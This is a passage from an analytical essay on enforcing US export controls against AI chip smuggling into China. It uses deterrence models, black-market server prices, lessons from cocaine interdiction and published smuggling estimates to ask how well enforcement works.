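Peters wants more agents and higher maximum fines. He told Congress in February 2026 that violators "exploit our limited numbers" (Commerce Department, 2026). The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* reports that the current civil maximum is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000 per violation. In Becker's formula, a heavier penalty always adds to deterrence.

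The political scientist George Tsebelis disputed this in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989). He objected that such formulas treat the chance of getting caught like the chance of rain, when it is set by an inspector who responds to what offenders do. If heavier penalties frighten smugglers, inspections find less, so the inspector cuts back on them, and smugglers return when they notice.

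A simple model, the inspection game, shows where this ends. A smuggler gains $200,000 from a shipment if nobody inspects it and loses $1.8 million if somebody does. An inspection costs the agency $5,000, and catching a smuggler is worth $50,000 to it. No fixed plan is stable. If the agency never inspected, everybody would smuggle, and it would then pay to inspect everything, so nobody would smuggle and inspections would be a waste. The only equilibrium is one in which both sides act unpredictably, at rates that leave the other with no reason to change:

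- The smuggler is indifferent when the inspection rate is 200,000 / (200,000 + 1,800,000), or 10 per cent.
- The agency is indifferent when smugglers use 5,000 / 50,000, or 10 per cent, of their opportunities.

The smuggler's penalty appears only in the first calculation, so changing it alters how often the agency inspects and leaves the amount of smuggling alone. For 1,000 opportunities to smuggle, the results are:

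| Change | Inspection rate | Illegal shipments | Shipments caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Smuggler's loss rises to $3.8 million | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 10% | 50 | 5 |

The number caught falls by half in both of the last two rows, but smuggling has halved in only one of them and is unchanged in the other.

Heavier penalties would probably be more useful in practice than this result suggests. Tsebelis's result requires an agency that inspects less when violations become rarer. If the agency instead kept its inspection rate at 10 per cent, raising the penalty even slightly would stop all smuggling in the model. BIS is closer to an agency with a fixed inspection rate, because Congress sets its budget in advance and its agents have more leads than they can follow. They are unlikely to inspect less if chip smuggling becomes slightly less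 common.

Larger fines may also help BIS win a larger budget, as Lutnick's argument implies, which would make each catch more valuable to the agency. In the model, doubling the value of a catch halves smuggling. A heavier penalty also reduces smuggling somewhat if the agency drops its most expensive inspections first, because the remaining ones are cheaper and worth doing even when smuggling is rarer.

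In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009), the sociologist Heiko Rauhut tested the model in a laboratory experiment where participants could steal from one another and pay to inspect. Heavier punishment reduced inspections, as Tsebelis predicted, but it also reduced theft. The drop in inspections when penalties rise therefore probably doesn't cancel the whole benefit, as Tsebelis thought it would. For chips, the safer conclusion is that heavier fines would deter more smuggling if Congress also kept the number of inspections from falling.

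### Reading a rise in cases

Chip prosecutions increased in 2025 and 2026. More smuggling could explain the increase, but so could more effort by investigators or better informants. Sun pleaded guilty under an agreement with prosecutors, who have not disclosed whether he is cooperating. If he is, his information could lead to several new cases in 2027 over shipments made in 2024. The November 2026 rule could also add cases by making more exports illegal.

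Dividing the number of cases by the number of agents would remove some of the effect of enforcement effort on case counts, but not the effect of informants. The share of smuggling brokers who are punished is a more useful measure because it is the risk a broker faces. Calculating it requires an estimate of the number of brokers who smuggle, drawn from a source other than the cases.

The best use of the case records alone would be to sort schemes by the date of the offence and compare how many were charged within the same length of time afterwards. Insurers do this with accidents because claims can arrive years late. Suppose prosecutors charge ten schemes from 2024 within 24 months but only four from 2026, with as many agents on chip cases and similar sources of information. That would be reasonable evidence that smuggling had declined, although the smugglers of 2026 might instead have learned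 to hide better. The comparison will not be possible until the end of 2028.

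## What black-market prices reveal about enforcement

Smugglers who fear losing their goods or going to prison will charge more to cover the risk. If enforcement creates that fear, a controlled chip should cost more in China than in countries where dealers can sell it legally. Analysts can observe this difference, called the price premium, without waiting years for a prosecution.

By early December 2026, a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips cost about $3 million in China, several times the American price. The gap could mean smugglers have become much more afraid of enforcement, but a shortage alone would also raise the price.

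### From a premium to a limit on risk

Suppose a smuggler buys a server in the United States for Pu and sells it in China for Pc. He pays a handling cost c for freight, repacking and false papers. He thinks there is a chance q that the authorities will catch him, and then he loses the server and suffers a penalty worth F in money. If he neither likes nor dislikes risk, he will trade only if the money he expects to receive covers what he expects to pay:

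(1 − q) × Pc ≥ Pu + c + q × F

Collecting the terms with q on one side gives

q ≤ (Pc − Pu − c) / (Pc + F)

Suppose a server costs $500,000 in the United States and sells for $1 million in China, with $50,000 in handling costs and a $4 million penalty if the smuggler is caught. A successful shipment earns $450,000, while getting caught loses the $1 million sale and adds the penalty, a difference of $5 million. The smuggler therefore breaks even when the chance of being caught is 450,000 / 5,000,000, or 9 per cent. Smugglers who thought the risk was higher would expect to lose money, so those who still ship presumably think it is lower.

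This is only an upper limit because the premium has to cover the risk but can be much larger. If few people know how to get servers into China, they can charge whatever buyers will pay, even if they see no risk. Competition would bring the limit closer to the real figure, since newcomers would undercut one another until the premium barely covered the risk to the last person willing to join. The gap also depends on the smuggler's attitude to risk. A cautious smuggler wants more than his expected loss, so his q is further below the limit, while one who enjoys gambling might accept a risk above it.

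The premium also doesn't distinguish the risk of interception from the risk of punishment, which chip brokers may face at different times. In the example, $450,000 would cover either a 45 per cent chance of losing the server and no risk of punishment, or an 11 per cent chance of punishment and no risk of interception.

### The price of a B300 server

Nvidia and its partners began shipping the B300 in September 2025. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, a B300 server cost about 4 million yuan in China late that year and 7 million by April 2026, after prosecutors had charged Supermicro's co-founder. In June, traders told the Financial Times that the price had passed 8 million yuan (Thubron, *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*).

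The steepest rise came later. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, gave a price of $2.8 million on 9 November. Later that month a Washington Post reporter heard quotes of $3 million to $3.4 million at a market in Shenzhen, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. In early December three resellers told the South China Morning Post the price was about 22 million yuan, as summarised in Thanh Niên's *Chip AI Nvidia giá cao 'cắt cổ' trên thị trường chợ đen*.

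| Date | Price in China | Price in the United States | Report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan ($589,000) | $500,000 | The Standard |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $550,000 | The Standard |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $400,000 | Thubron |
| Late November 2026 | $3 million to $3.4 million | $500,000 to $600,000 | Tom's Hardware |
| Early December 2026 | 22 million yuan ($3 million) | $770,000 to $1.2 million | Thanh Niên |

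(The dollar figure for late 2025 is Thubron's conversion.)

The American prices are a weak point in the comparison because they vary more between reports than they probably changed during the year, perhaps because the reports compare different configurations. Depending on which American price is right, the Chinese price in December was between 2.5 and 6 times as high.

Most of the Chinese figures are asking prices from anonymous traders, some of whom may have nothing to sell. 世界新聞網's *中國網紅秀Nvidia禁售伺服器 喊價300萬元 比美國貴5倍* describes a broker who flew from Nanjing to Shenzhen to find a B300 seller. He found 40 or 50 people waiting in a lobby, and everyone he asked was a middleman. Some sellers wanted a deposit before showing a Washington Post reporter any chips. Actual sale prices may have been lower, but several newspapers found the same steep rise, so there is little doubt that prices went up.

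### The limit at two dates

The table applies the formula to late 2025 and early December 2026. It sets handling costs at zero, because nobody outside the trade knows them and any positive figure would lower the limit. The $4 million penalty is the cost of a conviction assumed in the earlier example. A broker who ships 27 servers at once, as in one consignment in the Californian indictment, risks that penalty only once.

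| Penalty | Late 2025 | December 2026, US price $550,000 | December 2026, US price $1.2 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of the server only | 15% | 82% | 60% |
| $4 million for 27 servers | 12% | 78% | 57% |
| $4 million for one server | 2% | 35% | 26% |

The late 2025 limits are more useful because they are low. Even a seller who feared only losing the server must have put the risk at 15 per cent or less, and one who expected a heavy penalty for a single server must have put it at about 2 per cent or less. These figures are sensitive to rounding, since the premium would be a third larger if the Chinese price was really 4.2 million yuan. A broker who got a bulk discount also had a larger margin than the table assumes. Even so, anyone smuggling B300s at that price must have thought the risk was low.

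The December limits rule out very little, because a premium of well over $1 million is compatible with smugglers expecting to lose one server in four or none at all. A large premium is therefore weak evidence that smugglers see a high risk, although a small one is good evidence that they see little.

A large premium also makes deterrence harder. A broker facing a $4 million penalty and a 10 per cent chance of capture would have expected to lose money on a single server in late 2025, but to make a large profit a year later. According to 世界新聞網, the profits have drawn gold dealers, former bitcoin miners and beauty-salon owners into the trade. Many of them may be resellers inside China, who take much less risk than the people who move servers across borders.

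### Why the price needs a quantity beside it

The price of smuggled servers can rise because enforcement makes them scarcer, in which case fewer chips arrive, or because demand increases, in which case more do.

Suppose smugglers sell 1,000 servers a year at $1 million each, and a 1 per cent price rise cuts the quantity that buyers want by about 0.5 per cent. Economists call this a price elasticity of −0.5. It is a common estimate for cocaine, and nobody has a good one for smuggled chips. If the price then triples, any of these could be the reason:

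| What changed | Servers sold | Smugglers' revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enforcement cut the supply | 577 | $1.7 billion |
| Demand rose by 73 per cent and supply did not change | 1,000 | $3 billion |
| Demand rose to about 3.5 times its old level and smugglers doubled the supply | 2,000 | $6 billion |

The price is $3 million in every row, yet China receives more than three times as many servers in the last row as in the first. Smugglers' revenue rises from $1 billion even when enforcement succeeds, because buyers cut their purchases by a smaller percentage than the price rises. Those who stay in the business can then afford better paperwork and larger bribes.

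A falling price could also be mistaken for weaker deterrence. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets to Chinese-made alternatives, according to Thanh Niên. If that reduces demand for smuggled servers, the price could fall in 2027 even as enforcement deters more smugglers.

Even a fall in quantity would not prove deterrence, because blocked sales and arrests cut supply as well.

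### What pushed the B300 price up

The rise from 4 million to 7 million yuan is the price change that enforcement most plausibly explains. The four sources in The Standard's report said the price had been climbing since early 2026 but rose sharply once the grey market came under pressure. They linked the scarcity to the Supermicro charges in March, but also to demand. The Chinese AI developers MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen reported that use of their models in February and March had grown as much as six- or sevenfold since December.

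Some of the shortage came from Beijing's own decisions, which helped stall sales of the H200. By April the US and Chinese governments had both approved exports, but none had shipped because the two disagreed about the conditions. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) attributes June's prices partly to a freeze by Chinese customs on approved chips. According to Kasanmascheff's *Nvidia B300 Chip Exporters Have to Find New Buyers*, Nvidia later made limited shipments but had stopped them by 20 November.

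The November rule came too late to explain most of the increase. The price had reached $2.8 million a week before BIS released the rule, and it was only about 7 per cent higher in early December. Nvidia's halt of server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries came even later, and *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) reported it on 26 November. Traders may have expected restrictions like these, since Nvidia was already pressing its cloud partners to find at least 51 per cent of their business outside China. The rule and the halt will probably affect prices more in 2027, when servers already on their way have run out.

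The largest part of the rise, from about 8 million yuan in June to the equivalent of 19 million in early November, has no clear cause. Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in September and Malaysian officers seized 30 servers in October. But the cost of renting B300s also rose outside China over the same months, which suggests that demand was growing everywhere.

Black-market prices also include the sellers' profits. One trader said people in the business were earning around $15 million a month, according to a New York Post report summarised by Hindustan Times. Taiwanese prosecutors allege that one group made about $21 million on 74 B300 servers, or $284,000 each, as 世界新聞網 reports. Some of that may have been compensation for the risk, and some may have come from having servers when others did not.

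Expectations can push the price up further. The New York Post's trader thought supplies would run out within two or three months and that a server might cost $4.5 million by then. Sellers who believe that have a reason to hold servers back, which raises the price now even if enforcement stays the same.

### Comparisons that could isolate enforcement

Comparing Chinese prices with rents outside China can help remove the effect of worldwide demand. An index from the startup Liquid Compute put the rent for a B300 at $4.55 an hour in November 2025, $7.72 at the end of October 2026 and $7.19 in late November, a rise of 58 per cent over the year, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The same percentage rise would have taken the Chinese server price from 4 million yuan to about 6.3 million, but it reached 22 million. Rents and purchase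 prices don't always move together, but a gap this large suggests that most of the increase had causes specific to China, which include Chinese demand and the H200 dispute as well as enforcement.

Rents in China have risen by almost 10 per cent since mid-November, according to 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, while rents outside China fell by 7 per cent between the end of October and late November. A worldwide increase in demand can't explain both changes. The likeliest explanation is that the November rule pushed Chinese customers out of foreign data centres, so they now compete for chips at home and their former suppliers have spare capacity. Sellers have offered thousands of B300s outside China since BIS announced the rule, according to Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China*.

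Enforcement causes this by restricting renting, which can raise the price of a smuggled server without making smugglers more afraid of being caught.

Older chips provide a better test of whether the premium compensates smugglers for risk. James reports that the price of five-year-old servers with Nvidia's A100 had tripled in China by June, to as much as $82,000. The price of a B300 server had only doubled by then. Enforcement may have helped to raise A100 prices by sending disappointed B300 buyers to the second-hand market, but many A100s entered China legally before the 2022 controls, so the increase can't be compensation for the risk of smuggling them. Scarcity alone could therefore explain the B300's smaller rise up to June.

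One could also compare B300 prices with those of chips that Nvidia may legally sell in China. If smuggling had become riskier and nothing else had changed, B300 prices should rise relative to the prices of the legal chips. Downing reports that the legal chips were also running short, which suggests that demand had risen.

Prices along the smuggling route would be more useful still. The difference between the price of a B300 server in Kuala Lumpur and in Shenzhen reflects only the last leg. If Malaysia began inspecting much more outgoing freight, that difference should widen within weeks, while the difference between California and Kuala Lumpur should hardly change. An analyst would also have to allow for buyers from other countries, whose demand affects the Chinese price. One Shenzhen seller told the Washington Post that his clients included Russians and Iranians.

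### The 1997 cocaine price study

Drug researchers have tried to use prices to measure interdiction, with much better data. Since the early 1970s, the Drug Enforcement Administration has recorded the date, place, quantity and purity of the drugs its undercover agents buy. These are real transactions, and a laboratory tests the drugs.

In 1997 Crane, Rivolo and Comfort of the Institute for Defense Analyses, which later published the Peru study, used these records to estimate what interdiction was worth. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Two Cost-Effectiveness Studies on Cocaine Control Policy* (1999) describes their method. They calculated the price per pure gram of each purchase, put the purchases in date order, split them into batches of 100 and took the median of each batch. They then compared these medians with the dates of eight major interdiction operations.

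Cocaine prices had fallen steeply from 1983 to 1989. The three researchers fitted an exponential curve to the decline and assumed that, without interdiction, prices would have stayed on it. They estimated that the price would then have fallen to about $35 a gram, but the actual price was about $55. They attributed the whole difference, which they put at 60 per cent or more, to interdiction.

One study used a price elasticity of −0.5 and concluded that interdiction had reduced cocaine consumption by 30 per cent. On annual spending of $1 billion to $2 billion, each further 1 per cent reduction would cost $30 million to $60 million. The 30 per cent comes from multiplying a 60 per cent price rise by 0.5, a method that is accurate only for small price changes. If the elasticity stays at −0.5 throughout the rise, consumption falls by 21 per cent.

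The National Research Council rejected the study's conclusions for more basic reasons. There was no evidence that prices would have continued along the curve, and nobody knew why they had fallen sixfold between 1983 and 1990. The study also assumed that demand had stayed the same for more than a decade, although attitudes to cocaine and penalties for possessing it had changed. The Colombian government's destruction of the Medellín cartel might have caused the break in 1989.

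The choice of operations was another problem. A military historian had identified ten, and the researchers dropped two as not major. The council's committee asked how they had decided what was major, and whether they had done so before or after seeing the prices. It held a classified briefing in December 1998 but got no answer. If the researchers had picked operations because prices rose after them, the match between operations and price rises would not be evidence that the operations raised prices.

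Even if interdiction did cause the price rises, all but the one in 1989 were small and lasted no more than about a year. Peru's shoot-down policy is the most instructive case. By mid-1996 traffic on the air bridge had not recovered, but the American street price was back where it had been before the shooting began, probably because traffickers had found other supplies. An analyst with only the price would have wrongly concluded that the policy had stopped deterring pilots.

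The council also doubted that the policy caused the 1995 price rise. In the 1997 study's data, coca shipments from Peru had been falling for more than two years beforehand, and the fall sped up about six months before the policy began. The later Peru study found that 95 per cent of the potential flow was still crossing in those months. Both findings can be true if the coca supply was shrinking, but the disagreement makes 1995 a less certain example of deterrence than the later study implies.

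### Twenty operations and events

Layne and colleagues avoided some of these mistakes in their study of the 1990s. They tested 20 operations and events, and reported those that had no measurable effect as well as those that did. They used separate monthly price series for retail and wholesale cocaine, nationally and near the south-west border. Their model allowed for earlier prices, the season, patrol levels and hurricanes. They then added each event to the model with a delay, up to two months for most events and four to six months for those in South America, and checked whether prices differed from what the model otherwise predicted.

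For routes, they counted known shipments by air and sea in ten regions for each month from 1991 to 1999. If an operation displaced smugglers, shipments should have fallen where it took place compared with everywhere else.

| | Prices rose | No measurable effect on prices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routes changed | Hard Line, Border/Gulf Shield | Gateway, White Shark III, River Sweep, Two Dozen |
| No measurable effect on routes | Conjuntos II | White Shark I, White Shark II, Frontier Shield, Brass Ring, Frontier Lance, Conjuntos I |
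| Routes not tested | Support Justice III, Support Justice IV, Peru's shoot-down policy, arrests or deaths of major traffickers, arrest of the Orejuela brothers | Zorro II, the 1994 suspension of American support |

Operations close to the source raised prices most often. All three in South America raised at least one of the price series, compared with three of the 14 nearer the United States. Layne and colleagues suggest that smugglers could usually reroute around an operation near the border, so it had little effect on supply. If chips follow the same pattern, Nvidia's halt of shipments should affect prices more than a seizure at one Malaysian airport, because every B300 comes from Nvidia.

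The effects were modest. The shoot-down policy raised the national wholesale price by $3.53 per pure gram, and the arrest of the Orejuela brothers, who led the Cali cartel, raised it by $4.71. A month with a hurricane every day raised it by about $4, so an analyst who ignored the weather could easily have mistaken the effect of a storm for the effect of enforcement.

Some of the results may be flukes. The published price results cover 17 events and four series, or 68 combinations, and the researchers chose the best-fitting delay for each. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, chance alone would produce three or four apparent effects, and choosing the delay would add more. The researchers found 15, all of them price rises. Chance should have produced some falls as well, so at least part of the pattern is probably real.

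The suspension of American support in 1994, however, is evidence that patrols had not been keeping cocaine expensive. If they had, prices should have dropped when the patrols lost their radar and intelligence, but Layne and colleagues found no effect in any of the four series. That fits the Peru study's finding that the earlier patrols had deterred almost nobody.

The route results have their own weakness because patrols also collect much of the data. More ships and aircraft in a region will spot more smugglers there, even if traffic hasn't changed. When the researchers counted only shipments that intelligence had confirmed, Gateway, River Sweep and Border/Gulf Shield still had a measurable effect on routes, but Hard Line and Two Dozen no longer did. There was too little data to test White Shark III.

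The effects of events that happen close together are hard to separate, even with nine years of monthly data. Wholesale prices stayed high for 12 months from the middle of 1995. The model attributes the first three months to the Orejuela arrests and the next nine to the shoot-down policy, but this split depends on the delay the researchers chose for each. In November 2026, the new BIS rule and the news of Nvidia's halt came only ten days apart.

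## Estimating how many chips are smuggled unseen

The price of a smuggled server is hard to interpret without knowing how many servers are sold at that price. Nobody records that number, so analysts estimate it from the part of the trade that has come to light:

total smuggled = known quantity / detection rate

The detection rate is the share of smuggled goods that authorities or journalists learn about, including after delivery. If they know of 100 smuggled servers and learn about one in four, the total is 400. But measuring the detection rate directly would require knowing the total.

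### The cocaine database

The US government has come closer to solving this problem for cocaine. Since 1991 its Consolidated Counterdrug Database has listed known shipments heading north from South America, including those nobody stopped. In *Reliable drug war data*, the geographer McSweeney describes how officials from American agencies and partner countries meet every three months to review reports from informants, wiretaps, radar and satellites. They keep a report only if there is enough evidence of cocaine on board. Between fiscal years 2013 and 2018 they rejected 46 per cent of the reports.

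In fiscal year 2018 the database listed 3,854 shipments by air and sea. The United States and its partners seized or disrupted 245 of them, or 6 per cent; the six-year average was 7.5 per cent. Officials knew about the other 3,609 but did not stop them, so a high detection rate can coexist with a very low interception rate. Some official reports give success rates of 69 or 87 per cent for the same mission, but they count only the few shipments that ships and planes tracked.

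The database mostly misses cocaine in container ships, and it records more smuggling where there are more patrols and informants, which its staff call the "spotlight effect". When nobody seizes a load, analysts usually estimate its size from what that type of boat or plane can carry. The database's total flow for 2015 was 1,254 tonnes, far more than the best estimate of American consumption, which was 108 tonnes. Seizures and sales to other countries explain some of the difference. Other analysts blame uncertainties in the database for the rest, but McSweeney thinks that stockpiling, growing markets elsewhere or underestimated American consumption could explain it.

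Estimates of year-to-year changes are uncertain too. In the Office of National Drug Control Policy's *Cocaine Smuggling in 2009*, the database suggested that the flow leaving South America for the United States fell by 12 to 20 per cent that year, but an estimate based on coca production showed a fall of only 3 per cent. If enforcement had cut the flow by a tenth, an analyst could have detected or missed the effect depending on which method they used.

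McSweeney concludes that interdiction has persistently failed. The data support that conclusion about interception, but they don't show whether patrols deter smugglers, because the database doesn't include shipments that smugglers decided not to send. In Peru, there was very little air traffic when interception rates were 7 to 12 per cent.

### Known cases and an assumed detection rate

Nobody tracks servers as they are smuggled into China, so anyone estimating the flow of chips has to assume a detection rate. *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, is the most detailed attempt. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, so a newer B200 counts as about 2.5.

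Epoch AI made two estimates, one from chips that left legitimate supply chains and one from sales inside China. The first starts with allegations from 2024 and 2025:

| Alleged case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| Eight smaller cases | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| Epoch AI's total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

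(The rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

Two cases account for almost 90 per cent of the total, and neither has been proved in court. The Megaspeed figure is the number of chips the company imported minus the number Nvidia found at the company's sites. Epoch AI leaves out attempts known to have failed, so its list excludes the 1,100 servers that the man with the Thai companies tried to buy.

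Epoch AI then discounts the doubtful cases. It assumes that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers and zero to 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips went to China, and that reports are about 80 per cent accurate. Using the middle of each range reduces the 282,000 to about 153,000. Dividing that by a detection rate of 25 per cent gives about 612,000. Epoch AI's own calculation, which repeatedly draws random values for every uncertain input, has a median of about 530,000.

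The 25 per cent figure is based on other crimes. Epoch AI cites detection rates of 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud, and argues that chip smuggling resembles these more than it resembles drug smuggling. There is good reason to expect a fairly high rate, because catching a repeat offender can reveal all his earlier shipments. The alleged Supermicro shipments came to light this way, long after the servers had gone.

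A tax inspector can usually demand a suspect's accounts, but American investigators can't do that with a buyer in China. CNAS reports that Chinese law and a US-China agreement limit what BIS can investigate there. The detection rate for chip smuggling could easily be lower than the rate for tax evasion.

Epoch AI gives the range for the detection rate as 10 to 80 per cent in its main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a footnote, with medians of 25 and 24.5 per cent. The medians are almost the same, so the discrepancy matters mainly for the lowest estimates of smuggling. The table shows how the total changes with the rate:

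| Detection rate | All 282,000 alleged | 153,000 after discounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 612,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 353,000 | 191,000 |

The 90 per cent range for Epoch AI's diversion estimate runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million, very close to the figures in the last column for 80 and 10 per cent. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from a number that nobody has measured for chips.

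### Problems with a fixed rate

A detection rate can be the share of smugglers detected or the share of smuggled goods detected, and the two may differ widely. Suppose two networks smuggle 125,000 chips each and 100 small ones smuggle 1,000 each, 350,000 in all. If investigators uncover both large networks and ten small ones, they have found 12 per cent of the networks but 74 per cent of the chips. An analyst who divided the 260,000 known chips by 12 per cent would get about 2.2 million, more than six times the true figure. The known chip cases are just as lopsided, so if the rates for tax evasion and fraud are shares of offenders, using them could make the estimate much too high.

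The detection rate for a given year also rises with time, as more cases come to light. The charges against Greg Lui, over more than $300 million worth of servers from 2023 and 2024, came after Epoch AI made its estimate. At $25,000 per chip, the price in the Aperia and Li Ming cases, $300 million is about 12,000 chips. Epoch AI's estimate already included an allowance for undiscovered smuggling, and Lui's alleged shipments were presumably part of it, so it makes sense to raise the detection rate for 2024 and leave the total roughly where it was. Adding the chips to the list and still dividing by 25 per cent would instead raise the total by 48,000.

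Assuming a fixed detection rate could even hide a fall in smuggling. If smugglers move 400,000 chips in one year and investigators detect 25 per cent, the known total is 100,000. If smuggling falls to 200,000 the next year, but more agents and better informants raise the detection rate to 50 per cent, the known total is again 100,000. An analyst who divides by 25 per cent both times will conclude that smuggling has not changed. This could well happen with estimates for 2026 and 2027, since BIS is asking for many more agents.

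### Sellers multiplied by sales

Epoch AI's second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year, so it doesn't need a detection rate. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25. A month later, the New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024, and 204 to 12,000 chips a year for each seller. It raises the upper limit on sales for April to July 2025, when one company reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips.

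The geometric midpoints of the two ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips per seller, which gives about 120,000 chips for 2024. Some Chinese buyers import chips themselves instead of using a market seller. Epoch AI assumes that 82 per cent of chips go through sellers, which raises the total to about 145,000. Its full model allows for a few very large sellers, so its estimates can be much higher.

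The main danger is double counting, because so many sellers in this market are middlemen. If a chip typically passes through two sellers and both describe it to a journalist as their own sale, the estimate is twice as high as it should be. Sellers also have reason to exaggerate their business to a possible customer. On the other hand, reporters are unlikely to find sellers who deal only with a few trusted clients.

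For 2024 and 2025 together, the resale model has a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents and a 90 per cent range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. This range overlaps with that of the diversion estimate, which is mildly reassuring, but ranges this wide would overlap even if one median were three times the other. The two estimates are also not fully independent. Five small cases appear in both lists of evidence, and some of the $1 billion worth of chips that the Financial Times traced to Chinese sellers in mid-2025 may have been in the servers described in the Supermicro indictment.

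Epoch AI combines the models by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion side. The median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Averaging the two models raises the median and narrows the range, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Suppose two models each give 200,000, 500,000 or 2 million with equal probability. Each has a median of 500,000, but their average has a median of 1.1 million, because a single high draw pulls the average up. Picking one of the two models at random for each draw would instead allow for the possibility that only one is right. The median would then be between 530,000 and 700,000, the lower limit between 180,000 and 230,000, and the upper limit between 1.6 and 2.3 million. So 660,000 is a reasonable central figure, but the published range is probably too narrow.

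### Why the estimates resemble one another

The main estimates before Epoch AI's came from CNAS and from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a two-part newsletter article.

| Median estimate | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips, 2024 | 140,000 | Uses the CNAS figure | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | None | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | None | 312,000 | 480,000 |
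| H100-equivalents, total through 2025 | None | 452,000 | 663,000 |

These numbers are fairly close, given that the 90 per cent range for the CNAS estimate runs from about 17,000 to nearly 800,000 chips. ChinaTalk's total is lower than Epoch AI's partly because ChinaTalk assumes fewer of the chips smuggled in 2025 were new and powerful.

The similarity of the three estimates is weak evidence that they are right, because they share much of their data. For 2024, ChinaTalk took the CNAS median and counted each chip as one H100, although some were probably older and weaker. Epoch AI's resale model takes its number of sellers for 2024 and most of its estimate of sales per seller from CNAS. If CNAS overestimated sales per seller by a factor of two, the error would pass into all three estimates. Only Epoch AI's diversion estimate is mostly independent of CNAS, and it depends on the assumed detection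 rate.

CNAS considered two smuggling methods. In one, brokers with shell companies buy fairly small quantities from resellers. In the other, between one and ten cloud companies act as fronts, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and sending 40 to 99 per cent of them to China. CNAS put the chance that smugglers were using both methods in 2024 at only 20 per cent, because most press reports described small brokers. The two largest alleged cases since then each involve one very large buyer in Southeast Asia, so CNAS may have given the second method too little weight.

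CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual chips. Among sellers who stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and individual-chip listings about 400. Applying these averages to all the listings gives about 100,000 chips. CNAS calls the data patchy and likely unreliable. Some listings were probably fake, and several middlemen can advertise the same stock.

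All these estimates change as news comes out. In October 2023 the same researchers at CNAS (2023) expected smugglers to be capable of moving thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year, and they gave a 50 per cent chance that more than 12,500 would be smuggled in 2024. Their later median for that year was 11 times as high. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents when prosecutors announced the Supermicro case, although the announcement did not change the amount of smuggling in 2025.

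Research published since April has mostly added documented cases rather than new estimates of the total. Using Chinese procurement records and Asian trade data, C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and institutes had bought in about six months, and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. The shipments' value is about 0.5 per cent of the value of the alleged Supermicro purchases. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume of smuggling, and they are more useful for tracing routes than for estimating that volume.

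### From the flow to the interception rate

With even a rough flow estimate, an analyst can calculate the interception rate, which seizures alone do not reveal:

interception rate = seized / (seized + arrived)

If 660,000 H100-equivalents arrived, officers would have had to seize about 35,000 to reach an interception rate of 5 per cent, the Peru study's lowest deterrence threshold for smugglers who have never been in prison. Even if only 290,000 arrived, they would have had to seize about 15,000. In Operation Gatekeeper, the government seized more than $50 million in hardware and cash, equivalent to roughly 2,000 chips at $25,000 each. Unless much larger seizures went unannounced, interception alone was too rare to deter many brokers before 2026, and any substantial deterrence must have come from the fear of punishment.

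### Two verdicts on the same flow

The flow estimate covers only the chips that got through, but measuring deterrence also requires the potential flow, meaning the number that would have been smuggled without enforcement. Suppose 660,000 H100-equivalents arrived. If the potential flow was 700,000, enforcement prevented at most 6 per cent of it and was close to useless. If the potential flow was 1.7 million, enforcement prevented 61 per cent and was a considerable success. An analyst would see the same indictments and the same sellers in Shenzhen in both cases.

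Uncertainty about the arrivals makes this worse:

| Potential flow | 290,000 arrived | 660,000 arrived | 1.6 million arrived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 700,000 | 59% prevented | 6% prevented | Impossible |
| 1.7 million | 83% prevented | 61% prevented | 6% prevented |

The percentages are also upper limits on deterrence, since they include interdiction, refused sales and disruption.

Both potential flows are plausible, and the choice between them depends on what Chinese buyers would have done if smuggling had carried no risk.

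### What is known about Chinese demand

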